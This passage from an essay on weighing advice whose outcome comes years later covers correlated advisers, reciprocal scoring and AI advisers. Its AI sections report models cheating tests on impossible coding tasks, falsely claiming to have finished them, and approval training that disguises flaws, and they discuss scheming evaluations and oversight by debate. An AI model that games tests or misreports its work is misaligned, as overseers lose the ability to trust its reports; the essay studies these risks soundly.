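She could also ask more people. Three advisers with the 80% and 20% rates, each judging independently, would all say yes to 0.8³ = 51.2% of good directions but only 0.2³ = 0.8% of poor ones. If all three say yes, her estimate rises to

0.3 × 0.512 / (0.3 × 0.512 + 0.7 × 0.008) ≈ 96%

If the second and third advisers are only repeating what the first one told them, they add nothing and she should stay at 63%.

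Goldman worked out exactly when a second opinion adds something. Suppose adviser X has said yes. Then a yes from adviser Y is further evidence only if

P(Y says yes | X said yes, claim true) > P(Y says yes | X said yes, claim false)

A guru's devoted follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even if the guru is very reliable. The same is true of someone who agrees 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

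Most colleagues fall somewhere between repeating another adviser's view and judging independently. If Y repeats X's view half the time and otherwise judges independently with the usual skill, then after X says yes, Y will also say yes 90% of the time when yes is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Two yeses then raise the researcher's confidence to 72%, instead of the 87% she would reach with two independent advisers.

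The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, unless we have evidence to the contrary, we may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another once the truth is taken into account. It would then be legitimate to judge a view by how many experts hold it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same few others. Goldman is surely right about research directions. Specialists hear the same talks, sit on each other's panels, and discuss promising new instruments with one another.

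Doubts about whether skill carries over make such an adviser even harder to judge, because they apply to all advisers at once. If nothing about a direction reveals its value at the start, nobody's skill carries over.

| Three advisers say yes | The researcher's estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent, and their skill carries over | 96% |
| Two of them repeat the first, whose skill carries over | 63% |
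| An even chance that their skill carries over; otherwise each tosses a coin | 67% |
| An even chance that their skill carries over; otherwise all follow one fashion | 46% |

In the last row, half of all directions are fashionable, good and poor alike. Three unanimous experts then leave her only two points more confident than one expert did, because she can't tell whether knowledge or fashion explains their agreement.

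A person weighing advice should ask each adviser how they came to their view. Goldman describes two good answers. The adviser may have their own evidence, such as a separate experiment, or may have heard someone else's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none. An adviser who can't name anything they checked is probably just repeating someone else's view.

This also means that the majority view should not always prevail. Suppose five advisers say yes, but all rely on the same source, while two others investigate independently and say no. The five count as one opinion, and her estimate that the answer is yes falls to about 10%.

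### Fields without an independent test

All of this assumes that the researcher can find out somewhere how good an adviser is, and Nguyen asks what happens when she can't. He calls a field obvious if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed, as when a mechanic gets a car to start, and subtle if they can't. A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one, as particle physics is to nuclear engineering. A subtle field with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and the appreciation of art.

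The outcomes of research directions do arrive, and people outside the field can judge some of them, so research directions are not a true island. But Nguyen allows for near-islands, such as high finance in the years before the mortgage crash, where the tests are so difficult or obscure that the field behaves like an island for a time. The researcher's question is similar until year five.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that nobody can make use of expert moral advice, because only people who lack expertise need it and those people can't recognise an expert. His argument would apply to any kind of advice.

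Nguyen replies that almost everyone falls somewhere between complete novice and perfect expert. People with some expertise still need help and can recognise others who have it. A friend may reach the same conclusions as me much faster, or may see clearly where I know I have a blind spot. This seems right, and it applies to the researcher, who knows a good deal about her field and wants a second opinion.

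Another objection is that someone who judges advisers by whether they agree with her could never recognise one better than herself, because every disagreement would count against them. Nguyen answers with the example of an academic supervisor who keeps producing arguments that his student hadn't thought of but finds convincing on reflection. The student has reason to believe the supervisor knows more, even though they began by disagreeing.

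But the student still relies on his own judgement to decide which arguments are convincing. If that judgement is bad enough, he will be convinced by bad arguments, choose bad advisers and become more certain. Those advisers will send him to others they admire. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and stresses that nobody in it has to be lazy or dishonest.

A small calculation shows where the danger begins. On yes-or-no questions, let the researcher be right with probability s and the adviser with probability a, and let their mistakes be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

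s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

| The researcher is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 62% | 54% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 44% | 48% |

If she does better than chance, the better adviser will agree with her more often, so choosing by agreement works. If she does exactly as well as chance, agreement is useless. If she does worse than chance, she will prefer the worse adviser, and asking more questions will make her surer of the wrong choice.

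The problem is worse for groups. Nguyen takes up an argument by Sarah McGrath that people who disagree deeply about morality can't settle the matter by appealing to experts, because they will disagree about who the experts are. A funding board split over a research direction may likewise disagree about who is qualified to referee.

In computer simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, listening to everybody equally helped agents escape the echo chamber only if the more confident ones also tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs they held most stubbornly. Nguyen calls these results disheartening and concludes that on a true island the trap is inescapable.

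The researcher is better placed, because the outcomes of other directions in her field are already known. Even a rough test on twenty past cases could show her that her own judgement is less accurate than a coin toss, which she couldn't learn by talking to advisers she had chosen herself.

### How people weigh advice

In a typical experiment on advice, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. How far the final answer moves toward the advice shows how much weight the participant gave it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this weight in three studies and people's willingness to pay for advice in a fourth. Participants gave the advice less weight than their own opinions, a tendency known as *egocentric discounting*. They also quickly formed opinions of advisers, and a good reputation was apparently easier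 to lose than to gain.

People tend to give an adviser's estimate too little weight compared with their own, which *Seeking advice* calls the most consistent finding in its area. Averaging the two estimates is usually the most successful strategy. One explanation for the underweighting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. If that is correct, people will probably weigh advice more fairly when the adviser writes out the reasons for it.

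The right weight to give advice depends on how good the adviser is, so giving it less weight isn't always a mistake. *Context of advice* points out that many experiments leave the right weight unclear, but that it can be worked out in some, including Yaniv and Kleinberger's, where participants gave advice too little weight. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, partly defends those participants. They would have earned more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but they brought habits from a world in which trusting the wrong person can be disastrous.

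The lopsided reputations are harder to defend when the advice is about research directions. Most directions fail no matter who recommends them, so a success should raise a researcher's confidence in an adviser much more than a failure lowers it. If the researcher behaves like Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants, a failure will instead lower her confidence more than a success raises it. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with this kind of advice.

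People also form opinions of advisers without ever seeing an outcome. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) studied how they do this in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*. Participants made visual judgements with help from simulated advisers, with or without being told the correct answers. The idea was that people without feedback use their own confidence instead, so they come to trust an adviser who agrees with them when they feel sure. This let people learn which advisers were accurate when the advisers' mistakes were independent of their own, but they misplaced their trust in predictable ways when the mistakes were correlated.

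The agreement formula explains both results. On questions where the researcher feels sure and is right 90% of the time, she will agree with the 80% adviser 74% of the time and with the 60% adviser 58% of the time. That 16-point gap is twice the gap on questions where she is right 70% of the time, so agreement is most informative when she has good reason to be confident.

An adviser who has read the same papers and drawn the same conclusions will agree with her almost every time, and so will look better than anyone else by this method while being right no more often than she is. The method also works only if she is more confident when she is more likely to be right, which Kahneman and Klein's work suggests is doubtful for strategic questions. Comparing her answers with an adviser's is safer on questions about experiments, where she has learned from years of quick results when to feel sure.

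### Advisers who will not face the outcome

An adviser can know the right answer and still have reasons not to give it. Suppose advisers at a funding agency have a 15% chance of leaving each year, and it takes five years to learn whether a research direction worked. The chance that an adviser is still there when the result is known is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If advisers get no praise or blame for the result after they leave, the prospect of either counts for less than half as much as it would if the result came at once. The benefits of pleasing the researcher arrive immediately. This gives advisers a reason to be agreeable rather than accurate, and it gets stronger as the delay gets longer.

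An adviser who expects to stay in the field under their own name has more to lose. The researcher can raise the stakes by asking for a written, dated recommendation that others can read in year five.

Concern for reputation can do harm too, because it rewards staying close to the crowd. Suppose an adviser privately gives an unfashionable direction a 40% chance of success and a fashionable one 30%. A success with either would gain the adviser one point of reputation. A failure alone would cost one point, but a failure that everybody shares would cost only 0.2. The expected results are

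unfashionable: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

fashionable: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.16

so the adviser recommends the worse direction. The numbers are invented, but any large difference between the two penalties has this effect, and Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that reputations are easily lost suggests that the penalty for failing alone could be steep.

Herding also makes agreement less informative, because an adviser who follows the crowd only reflects what others think. Asking each adviser before they hear the others' answers prevents copying, but advisers can still guess what the others will say.

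### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying people for that guess. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Because the prizes don't depend on the outcome, the method can reward answers to questions that won't resolve for decades, or ever. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains the intuition: if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

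Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another may not lead them to do careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could make no effort and all answer zero, look up a figure and all answer 100 million, or build a serious model and all answer 500 million. Any of these wins the prize, and once the group has settled on an answer, no one gains by changing theirs alone. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who is known to do the work regardless. If the others believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, their best chance of winning is to do the work too.

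The most serious objection is that the method can reward a shared error. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average. Let θ be the true value, and suppose instead that everyone's information is too high by the same amount, b. Each forecast f then centres on θ + b, and so does the average of the others' forecasts, f̄. The prize depends on

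(f − f̄)²

and b cancels out. The forecasters lose nothing by being wrong together, and a bigger prize buys a more careful estimate of the wrong number.

Karger and colleagues consider a related case in which a forecaster expects the others to be biased and adjusts her answer to match. They reply that she gains nothing by this if everyone has a strong record, because such people have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions. But those questions could be checked, so the reply depends on skill carrying over to questions that can't be. Uncertainty about the same transfer of skill lowered the researcher's estimate from 63% to 44%.

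Private knowledge is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know should leave it out of her answer, since the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with facts that a diligent person might find, but not with an unusual insight that most people would reject even after hearing it, and a good research direction may begin with such an insight.

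Forecasters might also be lazy or collude with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to team discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

A randomised experiment tested the basic idea by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery.

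| Prize for | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. On the main measure, people who tried to match the panel did as well as those who aimed for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. On the other measure, which also reflects how well people judged their own uncertainty, the accuracy group had a small but statistically significant lead.

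This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a careful panel's forecasts as to predict real events. It is weaker evidence for the method as a whole, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for an accuracy prize on questions that would resolve within a month, which gave them a strong incentive to aim for the truth. Two groups predicting each other's views about the distant future don't have that incentive.

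The second study did have two groups predict each other. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But teams that shared the same errors would also converge, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

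*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with such methods on topics where feedback is slow or impossible. A funder could combine the two by asking both panels to rate a list of research directions that includes some old, obscure ones whose outcomes the funder already knows. If the panels agree with each other about the old directions but are wrong about how they turned out, their agreement about the new ones deserves little weight.

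## What changes when the adviser is an AI system?

Suppose the researcher puts her question to a chatbot instead of a senior colleague. It answers within a minute, cites more papers than a colleague would, and gives the research direction a 35% chance of success. She still has to wait five years to find out whether the advice was good. But her adviser is now software that a company can change, copy or withdraw, and this affects nearly every method she had for judging advice.

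### Advisers that leave before the verdict

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5* (2026), an Egyptian news report. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began reaching paying ChatGPT users in July, and OpenAI plans to remove it from ChatGPT on 23 December. If the researcher had consulted either model on its first day, she would still have had about four and a half years to wait when OpenAI removed it.

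Programmers can still use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, which connects other software to a model. Models tend to stay available longer there, but not necessarily for five years. In its *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI scheduled the December 2024 version of o1, an earlier model, to shut down on 23 October 2026, after 22 months.

If a model stays in service for two years, the outcomes of its five-year judgements won't be known in that time, even if it advises a million people. By 2031 there will be enough results from GPT-5.5's advice to measure its judgement very precisely, but it will be about ten models out of date if OpenAI keeps replacing models every six months.

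A model can also change while keeping its name. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, to make its answers more concise and less flattering. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5, existing conversations were to continue automatically with the default model, according to El Balad. So the researcher might ask a follow-up question in October and get the answer from a different adviser than in September.

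New models learn from more recent papers, which describe the outcomes of many research directions, whoever recommended them. In that respect a series of models may learn more from outcomes than any human adviser, although failed directions leave few papers behind. But even if the new model is usually better, the researcher needs to know how good its judgement is, and its predecessor's record helps only to the extent that skill carries over from one model to the next. She can avoid part of this problem by using a model whose developer publishes its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She can then keep a copy and ask the same model new questions in 2031.

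### Training on approval

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. This works well when the raters can recognise a good answer. When they rate advice about which research direction to pursue, they can't see the outcome, so they reward advice that looks right. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that a model trained this way will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

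Whether that makes reviewed advice less reliable depends on how training changes the adviser's mistakes. Suppose that of 100 pieces of advice, 10 have an obvious flaw and another 10 have a subtle one. A reviewer catches 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, and she never rejects sound advice. Training could remove the flaws she would have caught, or it could replace the obvious ones among them with subtle ones.

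| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Advice that passes review | Share of passed advice that is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| Training removes the flaws she catches | 2 | 8 | 97 | 7% |
| Training disguises the obvious ones | 2 | 18 | 95 | 16% |

The reviewer approves more advice than before in both cases, so she would conclude that the training had worked. She can't tell from her approval rate which case has occurred.

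Some evidence from programming suggests that disguise is a real possibility. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. But these tasks were deliberately made impossible, and a programmer can quickly discover that code doesn't work. The researchers accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They worry about harder tasks, where nobody has measured how many errors go undetected.

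The evidence about research proposals is more direct. *rTaste*, a study of AI research agents (Kanke, 2026), reports that models were strongly biased towards approval on SoundnessBench, a 2026 test of whether they can tell good research ideas from bad ones. Training on human ratings may not be the cause, because human reviewers of proposals also tended to assume that a method would work.

Suppose a model approves of 95% of good directions and 85% of poor ones. Its approval would raise the researcher's estimate that a direction is good from 30% to only about 32%, but its disapproval would lower it to 12.5%. She would learn little from most of its answers and a fair amount from the occasional disapproval. She could also ask it to rank several directions, since a model that approves of almost everything may still rank the better ones higher.

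### Copies with the same errors

When a researcher asks the same model for a second opinion in a new chat, the answer comes from the same weights as the first. If the model has learned something false about her field, both answers will reflect it. Using another model from the same company may not help much either.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had 19 language models rank 30 crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise. The rankings from the GPT-5 variants, excluding the smallest, correlated about 0.7 with the actual result and between 0.80 and 0.97 with each other. If the models' errors had been unrelated, we would expect their rankings to correlate with each other at only about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

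We can estimate what a second variant is worth. If two rankings each have a correlation of r with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

With r = 0.7 for each ranking, averaging two rankings with unrelated errors would raise r to 0.81. If the two rankings correlate 0.80 with each other, averaging raises r to 0.74. If they correlate 0.97, it raises r to 0.71, hardly better than one ranking alone. The models may agree closely because they share mistakes or because they all correctly read everything the project descriptions revealed. In either case, a second variant would add little.

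Models from different companies can also give the same advice. In Kanke's study, six models read recent papers and proposed follow-up experiments, each working alone or in a team of its own copies. For one paper, the four larger models, from two companies, all listed the same experiment first, both alone and in teams. Researchers who ask such models where to look next may therefore all pursue the same direction.

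Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about shared errors in assessments that combine many results. They give the example of ten papers that each present evidence that a new AI system is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Each paper's estimate of its own uncertainty may be correct, but if all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work, an error in that assumption could make them all wrong.

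To see how much this matters, suppose that a safe system passes each paper's test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. Ten passes then seem to make it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely that the system is safe than that it is unsafe, compared with the odds beforehand. Now add a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones. The likelihood ratio becomes

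0.8¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 5

More papers of the same kind will never raise it above 5, because there is at least a 20% chance that none of these tests can detect an unsafe system. A paper that checks whether the tests can detect one could be worth more than another hundred that assume they can.

### More advice than anyone can check

An AI system can outline a dozen research programmes in the time it takes to read one carefully. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use *verification debt* to mean the checking that someone still has to do before relying on a result. On their account, an unchecked idea does no harm while people treat it only as an idea. The debt begins when someone uses the idea to design an experiment or support another claim, and each further step makes a mistake harder to correct.

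Their example comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the flow of fluids and, a month later, released more than 700 manuscripts by AI systems on 372 families of problems. Mathematicians were still working through the first result, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of the others. Yet mathematics is easier to check than strategic advice, because a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language, while no such program can check whether a research direction is worth two years of work. Even in mathematics, people still have to decide whether the formal statement captures the original problem.

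The researcher won't read a thousand proposals carefully, so she will pursue whichever looks best at a glance. Whether the extra choice helps her depends on the correlation between how promising a direction looks to her and how valuable it is.

| Correlation between appearance and value | Success rate of the best-looking of 10 | Success rate of the best-looking of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 55% |
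| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −0.1 | 25% | 20% |

The table again counts the top 30% of directions as successes. A longer list helps her a lot even if her judgement is only weakly correlated with value. But if the correlation is slightly negative, she would do better to pick at random, and the longer the list, the worse her choice would be. The AI-written ideas in Si and colleagues' study had a correlation of about −0.1, but there were only 24 of them, so the true figure could easily be positive. Training on approval is still a reason to worry, because it makes advice look better whether or not the advice becomes more valuable.

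### How people come to rely on AI advice

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback tend to trust whoever agrees with them when they feel sure. This habit could badly mislead the researcher when her adviser is a chatbot. The way she phrases her question can reveal her opinion, and if the chatbot's training rewarded pleasing answers, it may just be repeating that opinion when it agrees with her. She would then trust it most on questions where its answers gave her little new information.

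Confidence in AI may also reduce the effort people put into checking it. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reports, and it could mean that confident users become careless or that people use AI for tasks that need less thought.

How a tool presents its advice seems to matter too. Csaszar and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI assistant affected whether people examined its suggestions critically or passively let it do the work. It also affected their confidence and how they changed their beliefs. Csaszar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kanis and others in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but didn't necessarily make their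 predictions more accurate, especially under time pressure.

As Csaszar and colleagues describe them, these two studies compared ways of using AI but did not vary when people learned the outcome. The effect of a five-year delay on reliance on AI must therefore be inferred from research on other advisers. Long delays should lead people to trust a model too much if it tends to agree with them, though their tendency to underweight advice could partly offset this.

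### What a frozen model makes possible

An AI adviser can be much easier to test than a human one. In an afternoon, a model can judge the 142 cases that the researcher's test requires, without the fatigue or resentment a human might feel. Old cases are suspect because the model may have seen their outcomes in training, but a tester can use thousands of new questions whose answers will be known within weeks.

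A tester can also repeat the same question under controlled conditions, which hardly works with a colleague who remembers the first time. Suppose the researcher asks about her direction in two separate conversations, saying in one that she is excited about it and in the other that she has doubts. If the model's estimate falls from 45% to 25%, she has learned that much of the advice depended on her mood. She could also change the name of the university in a proposal, or the order of two options, and see whether the answer changes.

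Kanke used this property to test whether an AI agent's research improved its predictions. Each agent read a paper and its program code, searched the literature, proposed experiments and predicted their results. A fresh copy of the same model then made the same predictions from only the paper and a short description of each experiment. The agent's extra research made no measurable difference to its accuracy. This test would be almost impossible to run on a human scientist, because it would require a second person with the same training and knowledge who had not done the research.

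A model also has no career to protect, so it lacks a human adviser's reason to avoid being wrong when others are right. Its training may still have taught it to prefer fashionable directions if the people who rated its answers preferred them. Its developer has interests too, and may publish only the flattering test results.

A consistent answer can still be wrong, since a model could give a direction the same 35% chance in a hundred separate conversations and be wrong every time. Test results also apply only to the version tested, so someone has to repeat the tests for each new model. Repeating them is cheap. In Kanke's study, having an agent propose five experiments and a second program carry them out cost about $15 on average.

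### The crowdfunding tournament

The cleanest way to test a model's foresight is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet. Csaszar and colleagues did this with 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps fund products that don't yet exist. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, models and people predicted which projects would raise the most, and the team publicly archived the predictions before the results were known.

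Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons in total, and its ranking was based on the number of wins. The models worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. 346 people with management experience made three of these comparisons each, and the team combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without technology.

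| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | about 52% |

Several other models scored above 0.60, so the result doesn't depend on one of the 19 models getting lucky. The evidence about humans is weaker, because the range of 0.04 to 0.45 that people often compare with the best model's 0.74 comes from just three investors. The best model's lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is very unlikely to be (p = 0.001). Combining people with models, or averaging several rankings, didn't beat the best model alone.

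If a model could rank research directions this well, with a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and their value, picking the top-ranked of ten would succeed about 78% of the time, compared with 41% at a correlation of 0.2. But crowdfunding differs from research in ways that favour the models. The outcome was an undisputed sum of money, known within weeks, and it depended on what many ordinary people wanted to buy. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict people's reactions from the vast amount of human writing they train on. That skill may help them predict which research topics will become popular, which is mostly what the backtests of research judgement measured, but it may not help them judge a direction whose value depends on whether nature behaves as expected.

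The comparison was also harder for the investors than their normal work, because they had only a short summary and couldn't question the founders or try the product. The researcher's human adviser can visit a laboratory and notice that the team members aren't speaking to each other.

The tournament gives some reason to doubt that a generally better model will be a better adviser. The Claude models came near the bottom despite doing well on common tests of ability. The smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, did better than the one with 27 billion. With 30 projects, differences between similar models may be due to chance, but the researcher shouldn't assume that the newest and most capable model will predict as well as last year's best predictor.

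### Predicting experiments and choosing among them

Kanke came closer to the researcher's own problem by testing what AI agents do with a new scientific paper. He gave six models seven papers on language processing, all released in August or September 2026 so that the agents would find little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments, set a numerical threshold for each result, estimated the chance of meeting it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. The agents made 415 proposals in total.

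A separate AI program then tried to carry out every proposal, including those the agents had ranked last, which removes the problem of unobserved alternatives. Three models judged each completed experiment for validity and value without knowing which model had proposed it.

The agents had some skill at predicting results. Their Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a rule that gave every experiment the success rate on the other papers. The average prediction of six models that had read only the paper and the short descriptions scored slightly better, at 0.179. Four of the six agents were too optimistic about their own experiments, and two were too pessimistic.

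Choosing among the experiments was harder. In 38% of cases, the agent's favourite was the experiment that the judging models valued most, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice. But the agent's favourite matched the judging models' top choice only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment it had written down first (95% interval −8 to 15). The agent's favourite and its first experiment were the same in 47% of cases.

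The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and to prefer those likely to meet their threshold for success. This is a poor way to choose, because an experiment that is almost sure to succeed may teach very little. Success also depended on where the agent set the threshold. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and the judging models rated all four results as supporting it. Three agents succeeded because they had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

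These results fit the distinction between tactical and strategic judgement, since the agents were some help in predicting whether an experiment would work but little help in choosing which one was worth doing. Only 5% of the completed experiments opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper and 24% checked one of its claims. The models judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

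A serious weakness of the evidence, which Kanke points out, is that AI models made all the judgements of value, and two of the three judges were also among the models tested. If models share a mistaken idea of what is valuable, the study would not reveal it. The study also didn't compare the models with human researchers, who may also prefer the first idea they write down. And since every experiment was going to run whatever its rank, the agents had less reason to think hard about the ranking than someone with a limited budget.

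### When the decisive test is unsafe

Waiting five years to see whether a research direction works out is usually expensive but harmless. It can do harm in *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans to have AI agents do most of this research. The agents would also steer it, a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise and includes judging whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

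Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. The institute's researchers argue that alignment can't rely on this. If agents wrongly judge the next AI system to be safe, people may discover the error only by deploying it, and the consequences could be catastrophic. The researchers argue that this could happen without sabotage by any agent, through ordinary mistakes that reviewers can't see.

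*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the institute, explains the difficulty as a choice between direct and safe feedback. A medical researcher can safely test a drug in a dish, but the results may not carry over to patients. Testing it on a patient is more informative but may kill them. A company that wants AI to make money has easier intermediate tests, such as letting the system manage a pretend portfolio, then a real one, and seeing how much it earns. The most direct test of an alignment method for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, would be to build one and see whether it behaves as intended. If it doesn't, people may be unable to act on what they learn.

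Because of the delay, the researcher has only weak evidence for five years. In the note's example, waiting longer doesn't help, because the only way to get the decisive evidence is to take the risk it was supposed to rule out. The decision would then have to depend entirely on early signs and indirect calibration.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has without a way to judge the real task. Or they could split a difficult judgement into easier parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person only has to settle one point. Some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same mistake more than once. Bowkis and colleagues argue that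 these difficulties exist but don't measure them.

### Starting with what experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a test score. In what he calls normal science, people check experiments, mathematics and predictions against established standards, and he thinks humanity has a good record of doing so. The hardest to evaluate is conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether it is right, as in philosophy.

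Much alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. The resulting AI researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating everything else. They could study how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks predicts its behaviour on others, look for ways to see what happens inside a model, and test whether debate helps people judge correctly. People would then use the improved methods to automate the conceptual research. He doesn't think success is assured, because AI systems might scheme and developers might not allow enough time or spend enough money.

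This partly answers the institute's argument. Bowkis and colleagues say that we can't know whether skill carries over to tasks nobody can check, and Carlsmith proposes to study that question through a very large experimental programme. But automated experimenters could produce thousands of valid results about the wrong question. Someone has to decide which experiments matter and whether their results apply to more capable systems, and this itself takes strategic judgement.

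A survey of work on AI systems that improve themselves supports the first step of his plan more than the second. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers and found that systems improved most when they learned from signals that were easiest to verify, such as a formal proof check, and least when they had to judge themselves. They also distinguish verifying an answer from the earlier problem of choosing what deserves evaluation. Better checking helps verify answers, but even a perfect proof checker can't identify which theorems are worth proving.

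### What would decide between them

The two sides disagree mainly about whether performance on checkable tasks predicts performance on tasks that people can't yet check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with research that was finished after a model's training ended. A tester would give the model the notes and results available halfway through a project, ask it what to do next, and compare its answers with those of human researchers and with what eventually worked. If the models that did best on checkable tasks also did best on this test, across many models and fields, Carlsmith's plan would look much more promising.

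The existing evidence is discouraging but limited. Kanke's agents predicted results better than they chose experiments, and the crowdfunding rankings didn't follow the models' scores on common tests. Both studies had small samples and short horizons. Studies with longer horizons have to use older models, whose failures may be weak evidence about current ones.

Other experiments could show whether reviewers catch the errors that matter. In one, a team would have an AI system hide mistakes in research papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. In another, people without specialist knowledge would use a method such as debate to judge questions that specialists can already answer. If the method brought non-specialists close to the specialists' answers, it might also help specialists judge work beyond their own ability. If the non-specialists became more confident without becoming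 more accurate, the institute's warning would apply to that method.

Another crux in the note is whether alignment research contains enough tasks with fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. These experiments can't settle that by themselves. People who expect AI to improve gradually can hope to learn from each system how to handle a slightly more capable one. But if ability jumps suddenly, methods that passed every test on weaker systems could fail on the first system where failure is dangerous.

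## How should one decide while the outcome is unknown?

The researcher can try the advice on a small scale, learn more, and stop if the news is bad, instead of either trusting the adviser or ignoring the advice. Whether this is better than deciding now depends on what it takes to get the extra information and how often it would change her mind.

Put the value of a success at 100 and the cost of her two years at 40, and let a failure be worth nothing. With a 30% chance of success, committing at once has an expected value of

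0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10

Declining is worth 0, so on these numbers she should decline. She would need a 40% chance of success to break even.

### The price of a pilot

She could instead run a pilot that costs a further 5, and commit only if the direction passes. Suppose the pilot works like the earlier milestone, which 80% of good directions and 40% of poor ones pass. She always pays for the pilot, pays for the project 52% of the time, and gets her 100 in the 24% of cases where a good direction passes:

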